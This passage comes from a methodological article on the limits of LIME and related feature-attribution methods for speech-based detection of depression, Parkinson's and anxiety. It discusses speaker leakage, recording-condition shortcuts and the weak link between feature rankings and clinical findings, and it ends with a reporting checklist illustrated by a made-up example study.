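Leakage could make a LIME ranking look either inconsistent or convincing. If the network recognises each person by a different feature, the rankings will disagree across speakers. If it recognises everyone by their formants, formants will rank first for every speaker, and a paper could report a stable ranking from a classifier with 97.7 percent accuracy. LIME would be describing the classifier correctly, but the ranking would show which features identify speakers, not which ones indicate depression.

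Recording conditions can be even harder to spot. Jouaiti and Ma found that loudness was the top cue in the dysarthria data they examined. Because loudness depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker, they equalised it across the recordings. The top features then became variation in the first formant and in the third cepstral coefficient, both of which could plausibly reflect poor articulation. But a classifier given only the silent parts still had an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for full recordings. An analyst who saw only the second ranking would have had little reason to suspect that the classifier was using recording conditions.

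The same test is less conclusive for depression, because the classifiers had not learned much. Using wav2vec 2.0 embeddings, they scored 0.74 on silence, on the first second and on full interviews, but always answering "not depressed" would score about 0.66, since about 76 percent of the participants were not depressed.

Testing the classifier on silence takes little work, so it makes sense to do it before interpreting any weights. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* describes versions of the recordings with only the patient's speech, only the interviewer's speech and only silence. Testing on a collection recorded in other rooms by other interviewers is a stronger check, as long as that collection doesn't have the same fault.

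### Agreement with the clinical literature

Almost any feature ranking would match some earlier clinical findings, because the literature on depressed speech covers so many features. Researchers nevertheless often treat such a match as evidence that a ranking is medically meaningful.

The depression study cites a review that links depression to pitch, voice quality and slowed speech, and another study that found the most robust associations with speech rate, articulation rate and intensity. None of the latter three appears by name among the depression study's top 15 descriptors. Pitch range and pitch variability do, but their values didn't fit the usual description of depressed speech as monotonous, so the study interprets them as "altered prosodic dynamics". That interpretation seems broad enough to make almost any pitch result count as agreement with earlier research.

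*Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care* (Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues, 2026) combined LIME explanations over all the cases in each of five collections. Shimmer was the most prominent feature for both stress and anxiety. The researchers associate higher shimmer with anxiety, which agrees with one earlier study and contradicts another. In their stress data, however, shimmer was lower in the stressed group. A ranking by the size of the weights would not show this difference in direction.

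There was also little to explain in the anxiety classifier's scores. Its AUC, which measures how well the scores separate people with and without anxiety, was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. After correction for multiple tests, no feature differed significantly between the two groups. LIME and SHAP still rank the features in such a case, and some of the top ones will usually appear somewhere in the literature.

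Lyberatos and colleagues describe their work as exploratory and call for further validation before clinical use. It is sensible to use these rankings to generate hypotheses. If a classifier relies on a feature that earlier studies also found, that feature is a better candidate for the next study than one picked at random. That study should name the feature and the expected direction in advance, and test them on new speakers.

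A claim about symptoms needs recordings of the same people over time. Yeh and colleagues studied word-level prosody in daily video diaries from people who responded to the World Trade Center attacks and who also rated their post-traumatic stress symptoms each day. Over 5,311 days of recordings, they compared each person's pitch, pitch range, energy and word duration with that person's own average. None of the four correlated with the day's symptoms more strongly than 0.04. These four features evidently don't follow symptoms from day to day, though others might do better.

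The same four measures had correlations of at most 0.044 with depression scores in DAIC-WOZ. But a measure of pitch range ranks seventh in the depression study, which used an extended version of that collection. Both results can be true, because the studies measured pitch range differently and a classifier can use a feature in combinations that a simple correlation misses. A high rank therefore isn't enough to conclude that depressed people have an unusual pitch range.

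The depression study attributes "causal relevance" to features selected in this way. Sarpong and Commey list causal readings among the common misinterpretations of attribution methods, including the claim that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. Altering the pitch of a recording shows how the classifier responds to pitch, but not what depression does to a voice. The sleep-deprivation experiment came closer to a causal test because it changed how much the women slept, though differences between recording sessions could still have affected the results.

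### Three heatmaps from 16 people

*A Pilot Study of VGGish-CNN as a Model for the Classification* (Rashidi, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between a few example explanations and a systematic result. The researchers recorded eight Parkinson's patients and eight other people holding the vowel "ah". They cut 189 recordings into 777 segments and trained a network on the spectrograms. The network's AUC was 0.987.

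All 16 people appeared in the training, validation and test sets of every split, so the network may have recognised their voices. The patients were also about 15 years older on average, and a model that used only age and sex had an AUC of 0.844.

The microphones also differed between the groups. The patients made their first recordings in a hospital sound booth and the rest at home by smartphone, while the control group used only smartphones. If each patient made one recording in the booth, the difference affects eight of the 93 patient recordings, so it could explain only a small part of the result.

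The researchers generated LIME heatmaps in all five splits and published three as examples. If three randomly chosen heatmaps all highlighted the same frequency band, that band might still be highlighted in as few as 37 percent of recordings, because at that rate all three would highlight it about 5 percent of the time ($0.37^3\approx0.05$). If someone chose the three because they looked clear, readers can infer almost nothing from them about the other recordings.

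Rashidi and colleagues acknowledge that the highlighted regions are not biomarkers and that they did not check whether the regions were consistent across participants.

Such a check could start from the heatmaps. A held vowel changes little over time, so frequency bands would be more useful units than patches of time and frequency. An analyst could average each person's weights by band, rank the bands for all 16 people, and compare the rankings within and between the two groups. For each person, the analyst would have to retrain the network without that person's recordings, and differences between the retrained networks would add some disagreement to the rankings. The comparison would provide some evidence about patients, though it would be rough because there are only eight of them.

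### What other importance measures would answer

LIME never uses the correct labels, so it measures what changes the classifier's score, whether or not the change makes the prediction more accurate. Some other measures do use the labels.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute LIME weight | How strongly does the score respond when LIME replaces the feature? |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | How much of the score does the feature account for, averaged over combinations of the other features? |
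| Permutation importance | How much worse do predictions get when the feature's values are shuffled between speakers? |
| Retraining without the feature | How much does the feature add to what the others already provide? |
| Retraining with only the feature | How well does the feature predict the label by itself? |

When features are correlated, permutation importance can make a feature appear relevant even if it carries no information about the label. Ewald and colleagues simulated data with two nearly identical features that were unrelated to the outcome. A linear model learned the term $0.36x_1-0.36x_2$, which is almost zero on unshuffled data. Shuffling either feature broke the match between them and made the predictions worse, so both features appeared relevant.

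Retraining avoids these unrealistic combinations. But if another feature carries the same information, retraining without a useful feature won't lower performance, so it helps to also train a classifier on that feature alone. Neither result shows whether the original classifier used the feature. The guarantees that Ewald and colleagues derive also assume the best possible models, and small test sets add noise.

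*Feature Importance* (2023) distinguishes a feature's importance in the population, its importance in a particular model and its causal importance. For measuring importance in the population, it concludes that Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, are much more complicated and require much more computation than retraining without the feature, but offer little extra benefit.

None of these measures shows whether a feature is a symptom or a shortcut. If Ellie's therapy question predicts the label, shuffling it or retraining without it will make the predictions worse, just as doing the same to a real symptom would.

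### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies in general. Its items include the model's output, the features, the baseline, the sampling and a faithfulness test, but none covers agreement between speakers or speakers who appear in both the training and test data. The checklist below adds these two items for speech, and its last column describes a made-up study of a depression classifier.

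| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of prediction | Whether a score refers to a frame, recording or speaker, which class it is for, and whether LIME explains that same score | One probability of "depressed" per speaker, averaged over recordings. LIME masks the same bands in all of them. |
| Data split | Whether speakers or sessions appear in both training and test data | 40 test speakers, none in the training data |
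| Shortcut checks | Accuracy on silence, on the interviewer's speech, and from age and sex alone | Balanced accuracy of 0.71 on speech, 0.53 on silence, 0.52 on the interviewer and 0.55 from age and sex |
| Units | Their definition, with any groups or value ranges | Eight mel bands from 0 to 8 kHz |
| Fill | What replaces a masked unit, and whether another fill changes the ranking | Band removed. Noise in its place gives the same top two bands. |
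| Samples | Number of altered copies, distance, kernel width, penalty and the surrogate's fit | All 256 masks, counted equally, no penalty, average fit 0.93 |
| Seeds | Number of LIME runs and trained classifiers, and their agreement | No random masks. Five classifiers with an average rank correlation of 0.80. |
| Aggregation | The formula, the treatment of signs, and the number of speakers and recordings | Mean absolute weight over 40 speakers, with the signed mean beside it |
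| Speaker agreement | Average correlation between speakers, with an interval from resampling speakers, and how often the top unit ranks first | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.37). The top band ranks first for 15 of 40 speakers. |
| Faithfulness test | The test, its fill, and the result for random orders | Deletion with noise in the group's order. Area of 0.38, against 0.46 for random orders. |
| Claim | The strongest of the four claims that the evidence supports | The classifier relies on the lowest band for some speakers. The study did not test whether depression changes that band. |
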